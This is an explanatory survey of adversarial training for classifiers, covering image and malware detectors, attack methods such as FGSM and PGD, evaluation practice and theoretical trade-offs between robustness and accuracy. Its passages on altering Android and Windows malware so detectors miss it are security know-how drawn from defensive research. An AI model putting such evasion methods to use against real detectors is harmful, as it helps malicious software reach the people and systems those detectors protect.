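# Adversarial training of very high-dimensional classifiers: computing cost, clean accuracy and safety

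## What adversarial training does and what it can cost

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "truck" or software files into "harmless" and "malicious". Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. While the model is still learning, its developers keep attacking the current version and train it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Standard training uses only unaltered data, and the resulting standard model is the natural baseline for judging the drawbacks of adversarial training.

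That cost may depend on how many numbers, or features, describe each input. A small photograph has a few thousand features and a program file can have millions.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted an image's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A viewer can't see the change, but it switched the label given by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

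Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to the number of features. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n features by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the total rises by 0.2 for 3,072 features and by 10.5 for 150,528, though each feature still moves by only 0.007. This comparison assumes the same m for both classifiers, which training does not guarantee, so sensitivity can grow with the number of features but may not always do so.

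*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) uses DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app is described by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera, and the average app has only 48 of them. The attack only adds features, and only in the app's manifest, the file that declares permissions and components, so the malicious code keeps working. At each step, the attacker adds the absent feature that the computation shows would push the network's answer furthest towards "harmless". The attacker can add at most 20 features, which is a negligible share of 545,333 but a large change to an app that has about 48. Under this attack, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units missed about 64% of the malware it had previously detected.

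### The objective and one training update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single min-max problem:

> min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the vector of features, y is the correct label, θ is the model's adjustable weights, and the average is over the data. The loss L is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker's change is δ, a vector with as many entries as x, and ‖δ‖ is its size under a chosen norm. The perturbation budget ε is the largest ‖δ‖ allowed.

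In the formula, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause in the current model, and the outer minimum is over the weights, which are chosen to keep even that loss low. With ε = 0, the problem reduces to standard training. If developers could bring the whole expression close to zero, no permitted change would fool the classifier. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network at this scale, so developers run an approximate search, called the inner attack, at every update.

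The cheapest inner attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. One update with it goes as follows. The training program takes a batch of images and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells it for each pixel value whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. It keeps only the signs and sets

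> δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

On the usual 0-to-255 scale with ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 becomes 108 if raising it increases the loss and 92 if lowering it does. The program then takes an ordinary training step. It computes the loss at x + δ with the correct label y, takes the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Because this changes the model, the program must generate new adversarial examples for the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the altered and the unaltered images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

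Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual inner attack, takes several smaller steps:

> next x = Π( current x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, current x, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within ε = 8 and took seven steps of size 2. Seven steps in one direction would move a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the total change within 8. The weight update then proceeds as before. Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a PGD update takes about eight such pairs of passes, compared with two for an FGSM update and one for a standard update. Faster training methods reduce this considerably.

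Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives some theoretical support for treating the attacked images as ordinary training data. It states that the gradient taken at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues also rely on experiments. For individual test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. Gradient search is therefore unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, but one may still exist.

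The attack used to generate training examples matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained on PGD examples sometimes gave every input the same label.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The size of the change δ is usually measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single feature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ0 norm, which is commonly called a norm but isn't strictly one, is the number of features changed.

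These budgets are not comparable across input sizes. An ℓ∞ budget lets every feature change at once, so the same ε allows a larger total change on a larger input. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12.2 on a 224×224 ImageNet image, seven times as long. Grosse and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ norm is no use for yes-or-no features, because every change has size 1. Malware studies count changed features instead. For example, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tried ℓ0 budgets from 5 to 100 in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*.

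A limit on the number of changed features still permits changes that would break the program. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, therefore restricted the inner maximum of the min-max problem to feature vectors that keep every feature the program already has, so the attack can turn zeros into ones but never the reverse. A program with k of m possible features has 2 to the power m − k such variants, too many to list, so the search still follows gradients and then rounds to zeros and ones, or sets features directly. They attacked only the malicious half of each batch, because an honest developer has no wish to make harmless software look malicious.

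Even an add-only attack on the list of features is a feature-space attack, because it edits the vector directly, whether or not a real program could have that vector. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, treat such attacks as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can do. A realizable adversarial example has to exist as a working object. One way to make one is to graft code from a harmless app into a malicious one, which also adds side-effect features that the attacker did not choose. The altered app must keep its malicious function, look plausible and survive the detector's preprocessing. In general, no procedure turns a feature vector back into a program, so the attacker cannot simply pick a vector and build an app from it. This problem hardly arises for digital images, because editing the pixels directly produces a new image.

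### How to measure success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after a stated attack has altered them, so it depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network and the budget stayed the same, but each attack searched for damaging changes more effectively than the last. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted change, because a better search may find failures that the first one missed.

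PGD itself can badly overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

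Measured accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's test kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack but 40.22% under all four. For 13 of the 49 models tested, AutoAttack put robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure. A version of the Mądry network lost 3 points, falling from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it has since become the standard test for images. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by it.

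Malware research has no equally settled test, and the result can depend heavily on which attack is used. Bostani and colleagues trained a network on DREBIN features against one realizable attack, PK-Greedy. The network detected 63.6% of the malware altered by PK-Greedy but only 0.3% of the malware altered by EvadeDroid, another realizable attack. Other malware papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly detected inputs that an attack makes the classifier miss. If the test starts from correctly detected malware, this rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy.

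Plain accuracy is also a poor measure of clean performance when malware is rare. A detector that labelled every DREBIN app harmless would be 95.7% accurate and catch nothing. Many studies therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious files that the detector flags):

> F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

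The useless detector scores zero. Another common measure is the share of malware detected at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that, for example, only 0.1% of harmless files trigger an alarm. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, call the detection rate at 0.1% false positives a standard metric. A false-positive rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless files, so a small shift in the threshold matters a great deal to the people who handle the alarms.

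### How large the inputs are

| Input | Numbers per input | What each number records |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | Intensity of one colour at one pixel |
| ImageNet photograph, 224×224 pixels | 150,528 | Intensity of one colour at one pixel |
| Windows program, as a list of API calls (requests to system functions) | 22,761 | Whether the program contains the call |
| Android app in DREBIN | 545,333, usually cut to 10,000 | Whether a given string, such as a permission or web address, occurs |
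| Whole program file, up to 2 MB | About 2.1 million | One byte |
| A person's genetic markers | Thousands to millions, depending on the study | Usually 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant |

ImageNet has over six times as many features as the Windows list, so results on ImageNet are direct evidence about very high-dimensional classifiers. Malware data sets differ from ImageNet more in the number of training examples per feature than in the number of features. *Towards a Robust Classifier* (2019) describes the Windows data set as having 14,772 harmless and 14,772 malicious training programs, or about 1.3 programs per feature. DREBIN has fewer than one app for every four features.

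More than half of DREBIN's 545,333 features are network addresses, most of them unique to a single app, and a classifier can learn little from a feature it sees once. But a list cut to 10,000 features can miss most of an app's strings. On a newer collection of Android apps, Herzog and colleagues found that the 10,000 selected strings covered a median of only 28% per app in the training year. Two papers that report results "on DREBIN features" may use inputs that differ in size by a factor of about fifty.

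### Computing cost, clean accuracy and safety

Adversarial training has several kinds of cost, and each needs different evidence. Computing cost, the extra time and hardware that training takes, is the simplest to define. It depends on the inner attack at least as much as on the number of features. Image attacks need only a few gradient passes, whereas Lucas and colleagues needed between 30 seconds and a few hours to make one altered program that still ran. One pass through their training data would have taken months, but they cut this to between one and ten days by running more than 140 workers in parallel. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* reports that a quicker method, which uses no adversarial examples, was far less effective.

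Measuring the loss in clean accuracy requires a standard model trained for the same task. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a clean-accuracy gap of −7.9 percentage points. Papers often omit the standard model's accuracy. Bunzel (2026) criticises this omission in *VanillaBench* and reports average gaps of −3.5 to −17.5 points on four image benchmarks. Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy. In Goodfellow and colleagues' work on MNIST, it reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

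Adversarial training is safe, in the sense used here, if it does not make the classifier worse in some other way, for instance easier to fool with an attack that nobody used in training. Low robust accuracy alone does not show that training did such harm. The 0.3% against EvadeDroid shows that training failed to protect the classifier, but a standard model might have done just as badly. Bostani and colleagues therefore subtract the standard model's robust accuracy from the adversarially trained model's, under the same attack and budget, and divide by the room for improvement. If the standard model scores 20% and the trained one 60%, the gain is 40 points out of a possible 80, or 50%. A negative gain would mean that training had made the classifier easier to fool with that attack.

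## What theory says about robustness, accuracy and the number of features

When a network loses accuracy on a benchmark after adversarial training, the result doesn't show whether a better network or more data would have avoided the loss. Theorists approach that question with artificial data whose distribution they know exactly, so they can work out the best result any classifier could reach. The same method isolates the effect of the number of features, d.

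### The effect of dimension on a linear score

A linear classifier computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with one weight per feature, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. As in the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does best to move every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Feature i then changes the score by ε|wᵢ|, and these changes add up:

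> largest change in the score = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, is the ℓ1 norm of w.

Whether that is a large change depends on how much the score normally varies. If the features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, the score has standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the ordinary length of w. The ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to √d, when all the weights have the same size. With equal-sized weights, the attacker can therefore move the score by ε√d standard deviations. For a budget of 0.02, that is 0.2 standard deviations with 100 features and 2 with 10,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these shifts are enough to reverse about 16% and 95% of the classifier's answers, respectively. Random changes of ±0.02 mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by 0.02 standard deviations however many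 features there are.

Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight fixed, so the attacker's effect grew in proportion to the number of features, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) correct this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Developers normally start training with weights whose typical size falls as 1/√d, because larger weights would make the signal grow from layer to layer. The effect of an attack then grows as √d, so increasing the number of features from 3,072 to 150,528 multiplies the effect by 7 instead of 49.

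The choice of norm matters just as much. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the score by ε‖w‖₂, an expression that does not contain d. But changing every pixel by a fixed amount produces a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is proportional to √d, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the ℓ2 budget should grow at the same rate for a fair comparison between image sizes. With this convention, the factor √d appears again for every norm they consider.

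### Input dimension in neural networks

For a small ε, an ℓ∞ attack raises a network's loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient with respect to the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this norm grows as the square root of the number of input features for a wide range of networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof holds only for the random weights at the start of training, and it doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and are common in image models.

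To see what happens after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They then trained a separate network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, all with the same number of parameters. Vulnerability still grew at the rate √d after standard training and after weak adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually removed it, and clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. At any level of vulnerability, though, networks for large and small images were about equally accurate.

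Copied pixels add no information, so the enlargement experiment tests the effect of the number of features alone. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs that were originally 256 pixels per side. Adversarial training balanced accuracy and vulnerability better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the extra features helped. The attacks in the enlargement experiment changed pixels by only about 0.2 on the 0-to-255 scale, so these results may not carry over to the attacks of up to 8 that CIFAR-10 studies usually allow.

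Another line of theory attributes vulnerability to the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs whose features all lie between 0 and 1, so that they fill a d-dimensional cube. In high dimensions, any region that takes up half the cube lies within a short distance of nearly all the rest. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half the cube to some class. The region of wrong answers for that class is then at least half the cube, so almost every point is close to it. With a small correction to the published formula by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the share of that class which the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after an ℓ2 change of at most ε is at least

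> 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest value of the class's probability density. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the share is at least 99.3% at ε = 1. With 10,000 features, the cube's diagonal is 100 units long, and a change of length 1 spread equally across the features alters each by only 0.01.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose instead that each class occupies only half the range of every feature. Its maximum density, U, is then at least 2 to the power d, and with 10,000 features the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 47, or 0.47 per feature. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data's distribution, not its dimension, is the primary cause of vulnerability. Their guarantee is also weak for ℓ∞ attacks.

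Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the assumption on three collections of images, of vegetable seeds, dishes of food and AI-generated pictures. They enclosed the images of each class in a box and estimated its volume. The volume shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, so U is enormous, and the bound is below zero for attacks of realistic size, which makes it uninformative. The estimate is rough because they had to generate many altered copies of each image for the calculation, but the margin is so wide that this hardly affects the result.

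The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply to real images, but attacks still needed a smaller change per pixel as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on images of 64 to 400 pixels per side and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool each network on 90% of the images. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the seed images, that threshold fell from 0.000242 at 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400, or from a typical change of about 4 to about 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale. The total ℓ2 length of the change, however, rose from about 1.7 to about 4.6, so by that measure the network was harder to fool on larger images. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

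### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Greater vulnerability does not by itself mean that robustness must reduce clean accuracy, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which it must. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

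With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features leaves the mean at 0.03y but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is right for 99.87% of inputs.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their average then has mean −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

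| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Some cleverer classifier might be expected to combine the two. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

> δ · p / (1 − p)

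In this formula, δ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, not a change to the input. For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The shift by 2η forces the trade-off because it gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have in the opposite class. In clean data, the strong feature indicates one class while the weak features come from the other only when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, so a classifier should follow the weak features on these conflicting inputs. In attacked data, such conflicts occur whenever the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time, and the classifier should follow the strong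 feature instead. The conflicting inputs look identical in both settings, so a classifier must treat them alike, and more data or a larger network would not help. Following the strong feature on these inputs gains 19 percentage points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

The conflict can disappear with a smaller budget. At ε = 0.01, the attacker reduces the mean of the average only from 0.03 to 0.02, and the averaging classifier still classifies 97.7% of attacked inputs correctly, more than the strong feature does.

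In this model, high dimension is dangerous only if each feature becomes less informative as features are added. Averaging many features makes weak evidence useful, giving over 99% clean accuracy once η is about 3/√d. At that η, the budget that defeats averaging is about 6/√d, which is 0.6 for 100 features, 0.06 for 10,000 and 0.006 for a million. Adding features would have the opposite effect if η stayed fixed. With η at 0.3 and 10,000 features, a shift of 0.06 would leave the average 24 standard deviations on the correct side.

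Tsipras and colleagues also proved that standard training produces a fragile classifier. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) that minimises the ordinary loss has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives accuracy p on both measures, for any ε below 1. They saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain strength.

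### The best attainable trade-off in linear models

The artificial problem shows that a trade-off can exist, but not how large it is in more ordinary settings. Theorists describe its size there with a curve. The curve consists of the models for which neither the error on clean inputs nor the error on attacked inputs can fall without the other rising.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the whole curve for a model that predicts a number from independent normal features under ℓ2 attacks. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, extended the analysis to correlated features and to an attacker who may divide a budget unevenly among the inputs, as long as the root-mean-square change stays within ε. For this attacker the attacked error has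 a short formula. If the coefficients are θ and the clean squared error is S, it equals

> (√S + ε‖θ‖₂)²

The attacker's power is proportional to the length of θ, so shrinking the coefficients can make a model more robust, but the model then fits the clean data less well. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1, the noise has variance 1, the features are independent with variance 1 and ε = 0.5. The true coefficients give a clean error of 1 and an attacked error of 2.25. Shrinking them to 42% of their size lowers the attacked error to its minimum, 1.87, but raises the clean error to 1.33. A linear model could not improve on this trade-off even with unlimited data and computing power.

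The number of features does not appear in this calculation. With independent features of equal variance, both errors depend on the true coefficients only through the length of the coefficient vector. In the plots by Mehrabi and colleagues, the curve moves as the number of features changes, but only because their coefficient vector gets longer when they add features.

In classification, whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on the attack norm. Mehrabi and colleagues study linear classifiers for two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ. When the features are independent with equal variance and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget, the same classifier is best for both accuracy and robustness. In the simple case where the attacker can shift every input by up to ε, an ℓ2 attack can move each input ε closer to the boundary whichever way the boundary faces, so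 the direction that is best without an attack is also best under one.

An ℓ∞ attack creates a trade-off between robustness and accuracy when features differ in strength. The attack reduces the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the best response is to reduce the weight on every feature and drop those whose class mean is smaller than ε. In the example with 10,000 weak features, each weak feature had a mean of 0.03 and ε was 0.06, so a robust classifier had to discard all 10,000. If all features had equal means larger than ε, their weights would shrink together, the direction of the boundary would stay the same and there would be no trade-off.

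Widening the model does not remove the trade-off either, at least in the one non-linear case that Mehrabi and colleagues studied. They fitted a random quadratic function with a two-layer network that had fixed random first-layer weights and 250 to 1,000 units. Clean and adversarial error both fell as the network widened, but a trade-off remained at every width. The inputs had only 10 features, as in most of their plots, and the formula was an approximation for small ε. The analysis assumes unlimited data with d fixed, so it gives no direct evidence about problems with more features than training examples. Javanmard and colleagues cover that case for linear regression, and found that adversarial training reduces clean error when parameters outnumber examples and increases it when examples are plentiful.

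Analyzing the course of training reveals the same shrinkage. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies adversarial training as d grows, with each update using fresh data from a mixture of two normal distributions. In high dimensions, the error varies less randomly and approaches a predictable curve described by a system of differential equations. For a linear score, the inner attack needs no search, because the worst ℓ2 change moves the score by exactly ε times the length of the weights. For least-squares regression with a single class, Sabelli showed that adversarial training behaves like standard training with a learning rate and a penalty on large weights that both adjust automatically during training. If training settles, it ends at the solution of ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a fixed penalty on the squared length of the coefficients.

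That solution is hard to reach in practice. In noiseless standard regression, a suitable constant learning rate brings the model closer to the best solution at every step. Sabelli proved that no constant rate guarantees this for the adversarial version. An attacked example keeps a positive error even when the model fits the original perfectly, so the updates do not shrink to zero on their own. This may partly explain why adversarial training is so sensitive to its settings, although the proof covers only the linear model.

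### Flexible classifiers and small budgets

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) are more optimistic in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They allow a classifier to divide the space into any two regions, and compare the classifier that minimises adversarial error with the Bayes classifier, which picks the likelier class at every point and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. They prove that the two classifiers' regions differ by at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, or a constant times ε if it is smooth, and these rates are the best possible.

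"Differ" here refers to the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region, within a bounded part of the space. It measures how far the boundary has moved, not how many inputs change sides. A small movement can be harmless or very damaging, depending on the number of features. With the 10,000 weak features from the earlier example, and without the strong one, moving the boundary by 0.03 in each feature places it at the centre of one class, and clean accuracy falls from 99.87% to about 75%. With a single feature that separates the classes equally well (means three standard deviations either side of the boundary), the same movement of 0.03 would have no noticeable effect.

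The rates improve greatly on earlier work, which had a bound proportional to ε to the power 1/(d + 2). At ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, that expression is 0.9995, and even a far smaller ε would barely reduce it. The new exponents, 1 for smooth boundaries and 1/2 for boundaries with corners, do not depend on d, which is why Morris and colleagues describe the estimate as meaningful for high-dimensional statistics. But the constants still depend on d. The bound for smooth boundaries grows like dε, and the corresponding quantity in the proof for boundaries with corners is √(dε). For the same ε and d, these are 100 and 10 before the remaining factors, in a unit cube whose diagonal is only 100. The smooth bound becomes informative only when ε is well below 1/d, which is 0.0001 here.

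The finite-data version depends more heavily on d. It requires roughly ε to the power −Cd training examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and only 100 features, that is at least 10 to the power 150 examples, far more than any real data set contains.

The limit of 19δ in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier. Morris and colleagues therefore read it too narrowly when they attribute earlier impossibility results to too simple a family of classifiers and describe this construction as one about linear classifiers. The two results are still compatible, because Morris and colleagues hold the data fixed and let ε approach zero, whereas the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the model of Tsipras and colleagues starts at ε = 2η. For fixed data, a small enough budget reduces accuracy only slightly, but in high dimensions that budget may be far below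 the ones people care about.

### Attacks that leave the right answer unchanged

In the model with one strong and many weak features, the attacker shifts the weak features, which are informative, so that they favour the wrong class. People usually use "adversarial example" to mean an input that the model misclassifies even though its true class has not changed, such as a picture that is still plainly a panda. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) study this second type of attack on linear classifiers in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. The true label depends on a score w*·x, and the trained model uses its own weights w. An attack that adds δ to x is consistent if it reverses the model's answer but leaves the true score unchanged, which requires w*·δ = 0.

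Such an attack can only exploit the part of w that is perpendicular to w*, in other words the model's mistakes about which features matter. Under an ℓ2 budget it exists if and only if

> ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|

where w⊥ is the perpendicular part. A model with exactly the right direction has no perpendicular part and is immune. Accuracy and robustness to these attacks therefore do not conflict in principle.

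A small mistake becomes serious in high dimensions. Suppose the correlation between the two weight vectors is 0.9 and the features are independent normal variables, scaled so that a typical input has length 1 whatever the number of features d. An attacker who can change an input by a tenth of its length finds a consistent attack on about 34% of inputs with 100 features and on more than 99.99% with 10,000, although the model's error rate on clean data is the same in both cases. The attacker can move inputs along the perpendicular part of w, and with many features this movement is large compared with the natural variation in that direction, which shrinks as 1/√d while the largest change the attacker can make stays fixed.

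More training data reduces the mistake, but in this setting no method removes it with a finite number of examples per feature. Vilucchio and colleagues call consistent attacks an irreducible statistical phenomenon under their assumptions. If the true weights are sparse, meaning that most features are irrelevant, exact recovery may be possible, an exception that could matter for malware and genetics. Robust training helps by penalising the weights in the norm that governs the attack. The effect of using more parameters than the problem needs depends on how error is measured and how many extra parameters there are.

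### What the theorems assume about data and budgets

Much of the apparent disagreement between these results comes from their assumptions about the data and about how ε changes with d.

| Result | Assumption about the data or model | Budget as d grows |
|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Random weights, as at the start of training; no assumption about the data's distribution | Fixed per feature, so ℓ2 length grows as √d |
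| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a bounded density | Fixed ℓ2 length is enough if the density bound stays fixed |
| Tsipras and colleagues | One strong feature and d independent weak ones | At least 2η per feature, which can shrink as 1/√d |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Known distribution, unlimited data | d stays fixed |
| Javanmard and colleagues | Independent normal features; examples grow in proportion to d | Fixed ℓ2 length, while inputs lengthen as √d |
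| Sabelli | Mixture of two normal distributions | Fixed ℓ2 length, while inputs lengthen as √d |
| Morris and colleagues | Smooth densities that differ clearly away from the boundary | d stays fixed and ε approaches zero |
| Vilucchio and colleagues, error formulas | Independent normal features; linear true score | ℓ2 length shrinks as 1/√d, while input length stays fixed |

The last row and the two rows for fixed ℓ2 length describe the same regime in different units. If every feature has variance 1, the attacker can change each one by an amount of order 1/√d, typically about 0.01 with 10,000 features. Vilucchio and colleagues choose this scaling because a fixed change per feature would make the problem trivial as the number of features d grows, since the attacker could reverse nearly every answer.

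Image benchmarks use budgets much larger than 1/√d. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.16 of a pixel's standard deviation, whereas 1/√d is 0.018. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified almost half of the attacked images correctly, although no classifier could withstand a change of that size if pixels behaved like independent features of similar strength. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can probably rely on broad patterns that small changes do not erase. The exact formulas for independent features are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a real image classifier must lose.

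They are an even poorer guide to software, where yes-or-no features have no probability density and the attacker's budget usually limits the number of features changed (an ℓ0 budget). In a linear score, altering k yes-or-no features changes the total by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all weights are equal in size, 20 alterations can change the score by up to 2 with 100 features but only 0.2 with 10,000, so adding features weakens the attack instead of strengthening it. If a weight vector of the same length is concentrated equally on just 20 features, the attack can change the score by about 4.5, however many other features there are. Spreading the weight evenly over 10,000 features is therefore the best choice against an attacker who can alter only 20, although it is the worst against an ℓ∞ attacker.

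## Measured training time

Nearly all of the extra time in adversarial training is spent on the inner attack. Training a neural network requires running this attack at every update, but for a linear classifier a formula can replace it.

### Counting passes through the network

Each step of PGD adds a forward and a backward pass to the one pair that a standard update needs, so with K attack steps:

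> cost of adversarial training ≈ (K + 1) × cost of standard training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training with K steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, so ten steps take 11 times as much. They cite an ImageNet project that used 30 steps, or 31 times as much computation, and ran on 128 graphics processors (GPUs).

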